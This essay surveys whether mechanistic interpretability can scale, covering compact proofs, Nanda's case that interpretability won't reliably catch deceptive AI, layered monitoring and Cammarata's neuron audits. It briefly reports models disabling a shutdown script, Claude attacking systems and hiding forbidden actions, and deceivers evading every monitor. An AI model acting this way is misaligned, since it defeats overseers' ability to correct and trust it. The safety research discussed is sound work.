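The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* include an example with several matrices multiplied together. The exact value of the quantity the researchers wanted to bound was about 1.8, but when they bounded it one matrix at a time, assuming the worst at every step, they got about 97, more than 50 times too large. With errors that large, they could no longer prove anything useful about accuracy.

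Real errors usually cancel to some extent. If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 1 at random, the total could reach 100, but it is typically around 10. A proof can't use the smaller figure without showing why the errors don't line up. In a deep network, the gap could become much larger. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about 280 trillion over the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.

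Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why these errors stay small. If they are right, a large network could work reliably for reasons that nobody can state briefly, even after researchers have found all of its main mechanisms. Mechanistic researchers may find this the most serious sceptical argument, because it comes from people who used the field's own methods successfully and then measured what was left unexplained.

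One response is to give up on certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, wants to combine interpretability with formal verification. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations in place of ones in ordinary language. Gross and colleagues likewise suggest estimating what unexplained parts typically do instead of assuming the worst. Such an estimate could remain useful in a deep network, but it would not rule out a rare input on which all the errors add up in the same direction, and rare inputs are what people worry about when they ask whether a model will ever lie.

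Later work has applied compact proofs to MLPs and to networks that learned operations from group theory, where researchers can use the proofs to compare rival explanations. The same slides list problems still to solve, including compounding errors, which grow exponentially with the number of layers, and automating both the explanations and the proofs. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discusses using proofs as a benchmark, so that researchers would judge interpretability by whether it helps them prove things they care about.

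Larger models also raise a problem that better proof techniques would not solve, because a proof needs an exact definition of success. "Output the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has written a formula for determining whether an answer is honest.

### Doubts about pace and doubts in principle

Some people doubt that interpretability will catch up in time, whether or not it could eventually succeed. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant. The page guesses that interpretability is between one five-thousandth and one fiftieth of the way to what it would need to tackle the big problems in AI. Each generation of models is much more complex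 than the last, so the page's writers find it hard to see the field catching up at its current pace, though they would still like someone to spend a billion dollars on interpretability research.

According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside these networks, for fundamental reasons. Speaking at a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute, he said people might get some interesting clues, but he placed more hope in making AI reach its answers through a process that breaks down into interpretable parts.

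His own research takes a similar direction. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would predict what is true without having goals of its own. Its training data would mark verified facts differently from people's claims, so that users could ask what the system believes rather than what a person would say. He argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. If this worked, people could rely on its answers without examining its neurons, though they would need some way to confirm that training had produced the intended kind of system.

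In April 2026, Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that there are theoretical reasons to be almost sure ordinary networks won't behave well. That November he appeared as a senior advisor on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes mechanistic interpretability as offering "a path towards understanding these systems". This sounds more hopeful than his 2024 remark but doesn't retract it. The survey also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that other methods miss, and a person can consider the research worthwhile without expecting anyone to finish it.

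## The case for partial understanding that is useful now

Pragmatists think it is worthwhile to work out why a model ignored an instruction, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network. Nanda came to this view after championing the field's most ambitious vision. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, wrote that this vision is probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

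### Why Nanda doesn't expect a guarantee

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda argued against his earlier belief that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. That belief, like Amodei's hope for something like an MRI scan for AI, rests on the idea that it would be much harder for a deceptive system to fake its internal computations than its words.

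Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no known correct explanations to check their own against. He suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either approach will achieve this for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without a major breakthrough.

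One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative, since a researcher who finds no deception may have missed it. He asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model before they could rule deception out.

A commenter on his post suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only those parts and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda replied that the understood parts might not be safe either. For example, a sparse autoencoder gives each feature an exact strength, and those numbers could carry information that the feature's label doesn't cover. The parts could also combine in unexpected ways, as in his later example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks.

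His main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all. Another participant knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of the part of a model it covered, even though that part was tiny.

Nanda says he isn't very confident in this forecast. Before superintelligence exists, huge numbers of AI researchers might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work, and he doesn't feel able to predict what they would find.

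### Several imperfect layers

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. The other layers could include behavioural methods such as these:

- A second model reads the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, and looks for suspicious intentions.
- Researchers edit the chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it.
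- Researchers question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies.
- Researchers set up situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

Interpretability is a useful addition to these methods if it fails in different cases. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor and a probe each catch 90% of harmful actions. Together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same actions. There is some reason to expect different failures, because a model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning may not have learned to disguise its activations.

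A third, equally good independent layer would reduce the misses to 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's suggested standard. But a capable deceiver would look for actions that every layer misses, so people can't safely assume the layers are independent for the systems that worry them most. Nanda therefore has the more modest aim of improving the chance of catching a misaligned model and making deception riskier for it.

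He also cares a lot about the period before superintelligence. Early systems could be powerful enough to do great harm but still be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones, and a method that helped only with these early systems would be worth having. Even for them, interpretability is probably not his first choice, because he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring would be easier to get working.

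### Google DeepMind changes course

Seven months later, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the team had also made them a lower priority, partly because simpler methods did better on several practical tasks. It now chooses problems whose solutions it thinks will help artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, turn out well.

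Nanda and colleagues said that models had become capable enough for researchers to study questions previously out of reach. They were also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour these researchers now considered important, that of large models carrying out long tasks in complicated environments.

The team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for its performance. Researchers have had most of their success with the legible structure and have made little progress on the rest. The team wants to find out how much people can do with the legible part, and accepts that their understanding will be incomplete.

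This change widened the range of acceptable methods. The team used to study a model's internals solely to understand the model, but a project now needs only to use the internals or to aim at understanding. Researchers can steer a model so that it stops recognising tests, for example, without explaining how it recognises them. They can also explain a behaviour by reading the chain of thought, without looking at activations. Nanda and colleagues say that this broader work isn't really mechanistic interpretability any more, and that they don't mind what people call it.

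They have become more cautious about small models too. They no longer think toy networks or tiny language models, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, are good defaults for exploratory research, because a researcher can too easily spend months on quirks that don't occur in frontier models. They now want an especially convincing reason for a project on a small model.

### How proxy tasks test progress

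The team's main safeguard against fooling itself is the proxy task, an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that tracks progress towards a more important goal, which they call the North Star. They usually can't test the North Star directly because it concerns future systems. They judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

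In early 2024, Nanda's team measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the six months of this work. The team learned more once it started asking what people could do with the features.

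Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a second group who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because the first group knew the goal, it could check the second group's conclusions. A simpler proxy task is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, then test the prediction by making the change.

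A proxy task can mislead people who concentrate on the score. In the hidden-goal experiment, investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Nanda and colleagues still think people learned something from the experiment, but they doubt that such a search would work on a model whose hidden goal arose by accident. They recommend regularly looking for ways a proxy could stop tracking the real goal, and replacing it when it does.

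They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their investigations, a model was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes prevented the shutdown by disabling a script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

The team found a more mundane explanation by reading the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without examining the model's internals. The model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

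The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues guessed that these models might treat the script as a coding puzzle, but couldn't investigate because OpenAI doesn't release the models' parameters.

For more open-ended research, the team sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks. Researchers can follow their curiosity until then, but afterwards they look for a proxy task that shows whether they have found something real. If they can't find one after a serious attempt, the team takes that as a bad sign about the project.

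According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey, who led a five-person team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks valuable as a final check but not very helpful during the research itself. His team explores an interesting behaviour with whatever tools seem promising until it understands what is happening. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful, but they don't expect most researchers to do as well with so little structure.

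### Anthropic follows a year later

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change across Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had historically concentrated on the ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks. In the year before the update, it shifted substantially towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

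Lindsey says that safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know why a model did these things, which its outputs alone may not show. Developers also need ways to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect future models. He adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

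The team still pursues part of the older agenda as basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from training, and it has started describing these processes at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components. In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott had urged researchers to begin at a higher level.

Work on decomposition also continued during the year of the shift. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, included a new type of sparse autoencoder. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) returned to the hope of reading a network like a computer program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they examined the connections between features in a one-layer transformer, looking for connections that were irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such connections can make two features seem to work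 together when they never do. If researchers could identify and remove them, the rest might show the circuits the model had learned.

### Why the decisions say little about scaling

The decisions show that two teams with direct access to frontier models no longer considered complete decomposition the best main use of their time, but they weren't measurements of how interpretability changes with size. Google DeepMind's complaint that existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviour is also some evidence that the tools had fallen behind. But its examples combine large size with long reasoning and complicated environments, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from size. The same team reported that nothing broke when researchers applied sparse autoencoders to frontier models, and said it couldn't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and money.

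Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the growing need for practical help. A team might make the same choice even if decomposition were going well but too slowly to help with this year's incidents.

The two decisions also shouldn't count as independent verdicts. Lindsey gave feedback on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement, which used his team's work on Claude as its opening example. The announcement came ten months before Cammarata claimed that people can understand most neurons in very large models. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz called that work important but said it didn't mean that anyone would soon solve interpretability.

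### Tools that could fail when people need them most

The main objection to pragmatism is that a partial tool can work well on ordinary cases and fail on the most dangerous ones. Suppose researchers test a lie detector on 1,000 lies. In 990, the model's reasoning contains something like "I should lie now", and the other ten are part of a careful, long-term deception. If the detector caught those 990 and missed the other ten, it would score 99%. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example themselves.

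Better test data would help only to a point, because researchers can't learn from examples of plans that a model successfully hides. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. One reader of his May 2025 post worried that developers would trust their tools to catch everything and make decisions on that basis.

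*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism. Interpretability methods take more resources to use than methods that only examine behaviour, but researchers compare the two on the same tasks. Researchers then continue the work that scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. If this happened across the field, they might lack the knowledge they needed when success on a proxy task no longer meant progress towards the real goal.

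Some commenters on Google DeepMind's announcement also thought it would discourage major discoveries. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

Nanda and colleagues accept that they might miss breakthroughs by focusing on practical tasks, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They would like part of the field to continue such research, but think its appeal already attracts more researchers than its value justifies.

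For the hardest cases, advocates of partial understanding answer that ambitious interpretability doesn't currently offer a better safeguard. Its supporters would also have to show that they hadn't missed anything, and the poor test results Gao reports suggest they are far from doing so. This is a good reason not to wait for full understanding, but it doesn't show that partial tools will be adequate.

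The pragmatists' case depends largely on their expectation that the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. Developers could then discover many of their tools' failures on weaker models, where mistakes do less harm, and improve the tools in time. But if models became good at concealment before anyone noticed, the tools could keep passing every proxy task after they had stopped working.

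## Whether neurons become easier or harder to read as networks grow

Olah suggested in 2019 that growth might eventually make networks easier to read, an idea that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable models are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires and use confused approximations instead. Models become easier to understand again when they are strong enough to learn crisp concepts that people would recognise. They may become harder again once they pass human ability and start using concepts that are alien to people.

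For example, a small network that sorts photographs might have too few neurons for a good dog detector and instead use a neuron that responds to anything brown and furry near the centre of the picture. A larger network could have separate neurons for snouts, ears and fur, which would be easier to name.

Nobody knows where today's models lie on this curve. It plots legibility against ability, which only loosely follows the number of parameters, and it has no numerical scale. If legibility dropped between one model and the next, both could still be in the dip or both could be past the peak. A single comparison can't refute the conjecture, but measurements on many models could show whether legibility is currently rising or falling.

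### People judge nine image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made such a comparison in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Their participants saw some images that strongly activated a unit, such as a neuron, and others that activated it as little as possible. They then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, but someone who had worked out what the unit responded to should do much better.

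The team collected more than 120,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. The oldest, GoogLeNet, dates from 2014 and is the network that Olah and colleagues studied under the name InceptionV1. Some of the others were much larger or were trained on far more images, about 400 million in one case compared with GoogLeNet's 1.3 million. The team found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. None of the other models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest appeared to be harder.

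The nine models differed in design and training as well as size, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of size. It also didn't measure how many meanings a unit has. If a unit's example images include cats and cars, and one of the new images shows a car, a participant can answer correctly without seeing any connection between cats and cars. Participants did worse when the new images activated the unit less extremely, which suggests that they had learned little from the strongest examples about how the unit usually behaves.

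The result also makes some of the early evidence for the ambitious view look less typical, because Olah and colleagues found their clearest circuits in a network that was at least as readable as any of the eight others.

### GPT-4 explains every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Asking people about 767 units took more than 120,000 answers, so nobody could use this method on a whole language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, gave the job to GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they applied a three-step method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

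1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives the explanation and some other text, without the real activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron would respond to each token if the explanation were correct.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the explanation is useless.

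To illustrate how the score works, suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron also responds to percentages.

| | The | meeting | is | on | Tuesday | Prices | rose | nine | percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.98 on the first sentence alone but falls to 0.63 on both sentences together. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for, so the explanation accounts for about 40% of the variation across both sentences.

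A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The neuron might have two unrelated meanings, or GPT-4 might have missed a single meaning that covers both days and percentages. GPT-4 might also have written a good explanation and then applied it badly.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, in tests that included the passages to which each neuron responded most strongly. When Bills and colleagues used only randomly chosen text, the number fell to 732, or about 0.2%. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limitations were probably not the only problem.

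Bills and colleagues also applied the method to language models of several sizes. Average scores fell as the models grew, and OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. This is the most direct early evidence that growth makes neurons harder to read. But GPT-4 wrote the explanations for every model. If larger models have more specialised neurons, it might have described them too broadly and scored badly even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

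### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata reached a much more hopeful conclusion in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which he published on 15 October 2026. He had worked on both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 study, so he was revising conclusions he had helped establish.

Cammarata's best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a clear case of polysemanticity, because it responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

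The neuron's other responses support this explanation. According to Head Topics, bullet trains and pool-table corners also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. A detector that merely combined cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to a pool table. The Hindustan Times adds that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the two share the V shape. This makes his claim more modest. He has a good explanation of why the network grouped them, but a researcher who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

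According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects, and Cammarata believes nobody had noticed them before. Researchers had been describing neurons with nouns, and Cammarata says he can often make progress by asking how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

### Generalisation or superposition

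Superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons, because features that rarely occur together seldom interfere. Cammarata thinks most sharing comes instead from what he calls recursive generalisation. In his account, a neuron first learns one pattern, then extends to related ones, each of which can lead to more.

In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last patterns might conclude that the neuron was an arbitrary mixture, even though each step in between makes sense.

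Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and numbers. Cammarata found "pr" in these too when he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses. Until then, he thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture.

He attributes some confusing neurons to generalisation and others to poor tools, poor explanations, and networks that learned badly because of their design or training data. He also accepts that superposition may explain some of them. Several of these problems should become less common as models improve, and he expects bigger models to learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One neuron he describes responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. If he is right, today's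 language models are on the rising part of Olah's curve.

The difference between the two theories matters in practice. If a neuron's meanings are related, a researcher who knows one has some idea where to look for the others. If the network combined them arbitrarily, the researcher has to find each one separately.

But people are good at finding connections after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example shows how a real theme could escape notice, but also how easily someone could invent one, since many other countries produce most of these things too. To test the theme, a researcher could check whether the neuron responds to Italian products that aren't on the list and ignores kiwifruit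 from New Zealand.

Researchers could also measure how often investigators find themes that aren't there. They could mix the examples that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons, present the mixture as if it came from one neuron, and ask investigators to explain it. If investigators confidently explained many of these false neurons, their explanations of real ones would be less trustworthy.

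### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

Cammarata also returned to the language model GPT-2 XL, this time with modern AI tools, and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained.

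It would be easy to conclude that researchers could read 1.7% of neurons in 2023 and 90% in 2026. Mowshowitz warns that the figures aren't like for like, and they differ in almost every respect:

| Study | What researchers examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues (2023) | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | A short explanation predicts about half of the variation in activations | 1.7% |
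| Cammarata (2026) | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata (2026) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

The standard for success probably makes the largest difference. Bills and colleagues required an explanation to predict how strongly the neuron activated. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, because small offshoots and weak responses to other text can account for much of the variation in its activations. In the invented example above, an investigator who considered the response to percentages a minor offshoot would count the neuron as a success despite its score of only 0.63.

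Before 2026, researchers using looser standards got much higher figures. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic experiment, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary model. The share rose to 60% when Anthropic changed the function that turns each neuron's input into its activation. Even 35% is about 20 times 1.7%, and people reached it without the AI tools available in 2026.

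The Qwen3-32B figure also uses a different unit, counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron in GPT-2 XL can produce only very small negative activations, so it effectively has one pole. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, and the result can be large in either direction. If its positive pole responded only to cooking and its negative pole only to tax law, Cammarata's method would count two successes, although many researchers would call the neuron polysemantic.

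If 90% of poles are clear, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two clear poles. The share is 80% if every unclear pole belongs to a different neuron, and 90% if both poles are unclear in every neuron that has an unclear pole. The share of neurons with one meaning across both poles could be much lower.

Comparing the two figures for GPT-2 XL is fairer because the network hasn't changed since 2019. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% must therefore come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, rather than from better learning or larger size. The two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

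### How precise the estimates are

A random sample of 500 neurons is large enough to show that a result of 70% isn't a fluke. The standard error is the square root of (0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about two percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The true figure is therefore probably between 66% and 74%, or between about 203,000 and 227,000 neurons in the whole network.

This calculation assumes that the investigators judged every neuron correctly, and errors of judgement could be much larger. Suppose only 55% of neurons had one main meaning, and investigators mistakenly found a unifying theme in a third of the others. They would report 70%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, because they would make the same kind of mistake again. Head Topics reports that the Qwen3-32B percentages also depend on the thresholds used.

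A sample is also likely to miss rare neurons that might matter a great deal. If 100 neurons in GPT-2 XL contributed to some dangerous behaviour, a random sample of 500 would have about a 15% chance of including any of them.

Even a small unexplained percentage amounts to many poles in a large model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.64 million neurons and 3.28 million poles. If 2–4% of those poles were unexplained, that would be about 66,000 to 131,000 poles. Another 229,000 or so would have two related functions.

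Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and promised more detail in a companion paper. If the same 2–4% applied to both poles of Kimi K3's 253 million expert units, about 10 to 20 million poles would be unexplained. Kimi K3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so similar percentages would mean that legibility had barely changed with size. But the number of unexplained poles, and the work of examining them, would still grow with the model.

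The increase from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B is consistent with better models being easier to read. It doesn't establish a trend, because the two models also differ in age, training data and the type of neuron they use, and one percentage is of neurons while the other is of poles. A stronger test would have investigators judge neurons from several models of different sizes, all trained in the same way, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

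### How other researchers responded

The essay contradicted what most of the field believed. As recently as January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental challenge to interpreting neurons in large language models. Some people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's work as a historic discovery. Interpretability researchers were generally calmer, and Mowshowitz quotes one observer who said that many of them, including Leo Gao, considered it merely "fine".

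Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Part of this disagreement is about words. In the essay, Cammarata proposes that researchers treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He argues that the grouping probably didn't cause problems for the network, because the meanings are similar within the network's computation. In his opinion, calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has explained it yet.

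A researcher monitoring a model still needs to know when a neuron will fire. If they labelled the "iy" neuron "the letters iy", they would misread it every time a user wrote "do it yourself", even if the neuron had acquired that second meaning in a sensible way. Cammarata's theory could help them find the missing meaning, but it doesn't make the label accurate. This is a good reason to take Nanda's objection seriously even if recursive generalisation is correct.

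The prediction test that Bills and colleagues used could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could write an explanation for each of Cammarata's 500 neurons, including the offshoots, and use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. If most explanations scored well, the definition of a single meaning would matter much less. Low scores could mean that the neurons have recognisable themes but are not well understood.

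Nanda also says that a full understanding requires an account of how neurons combine into circuits, which an audit of separate neurons can't provide. Cammarata has moved away from treating neurons as labels. Hyperdimensional quotes him as now thinking of them "more as control flow", meaning that a neuron often lets some information through the network and blocks other information. If so, to explain a neuron, researchers need to know how it affects later parts of the network as well as what activates it.

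The essay hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Cammarata calls his theory a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary. His reinterpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is convincing because other people can check it against new images. His percentages are much harder to assess, since they depend on thousands of small decisions about which meanings are related.

### Clean neurons can still overlap

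Even if nearly every neuron had one meaning, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses the difference between the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. Polysemanticity concerns what a neuron responds to, while superposition concerns whether a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose it has two neurons and represents only two features, cats and cars. It could represent cats by making both neurons positive, and cars by making the first positive and the second negative. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features' directions would be at right angles, so they wouldn't interfere. A researcher who measured along those directions could separate the features perfectly.

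The running sum that connects a network's layers can be hard to read even if each neuron has a perfectly clear job. In Qwen3-32B, the sum has 5,120 entries, but about 1.64 million neurons add patterns to it, so many of those patterns must overlap.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT measured a similar kind of overlap in real models. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they examined the output layers of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These layers store a direction for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, but even its largest version has only 1,600 dimensions. The team found that the models represented all their tokens in overlapping directions, and that doubling a model's width roughly halved the overlap's strength.

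This is evidence that superposition occurs in real language models, but the team measured the directions of tokens, not the meanings of neurons, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's audits. It also suggests that growth might help by weakening overlaps. If the same relationship held for the running sum, a typical overlap in Kimi K3 would be about 4.5 times weaker than in GPT-2 XL, though hundreds of times as many units would add to the sum.

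Researchers who study individual neurons can avoid some of this interference, because they can record a neuron's activation before the neuron adds its pattern to the sum. Anyone who works with the sum would still have to separate the overlapping directions, even if every neuron were easy to read.

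## Whether learned feature dictionaries can cover a large model

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the running sum after one layer, so its feature dictionary describes only that place in the network. Olah hopes to check a list of features instead of every possible input, but this works only if such a dictionary can include everything that matters in a large model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

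An SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the original activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

strength of feature i: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss: |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

Here x is the list of activations, eᵢ is the pattern that the encoder compares with x, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ, bᵢ and c to reduce the average loss over billions of activations. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features, and researchers choose λ to set the size of the penalty.

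The penalty makes the problem solvable. In the earlier example of three features sharing two dimensions, the arrows for A, B and C cancel when added together, so one unit of A produces the same point as two units of A plus one each of B and C. The activations can't show which description is right, but the penalty favours the first because its total strength is 1 rather than 4. This is a good choice if features are rare, but not if they often occur together.

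The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a feature's true strength is a, and no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE's estimate f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is a − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength of 0.1 or less is set to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer active features for people to read, but omits more of the features that were present.

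Later versions avoid the shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept only the k strongest features for each input, set the rest to zero and dropped the penalty. They also pointed out that low error with few active features isn't enough, because an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature.

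### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and argued that the typical feature was much easier to interpret than a neuron. Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a commercial model.

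Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

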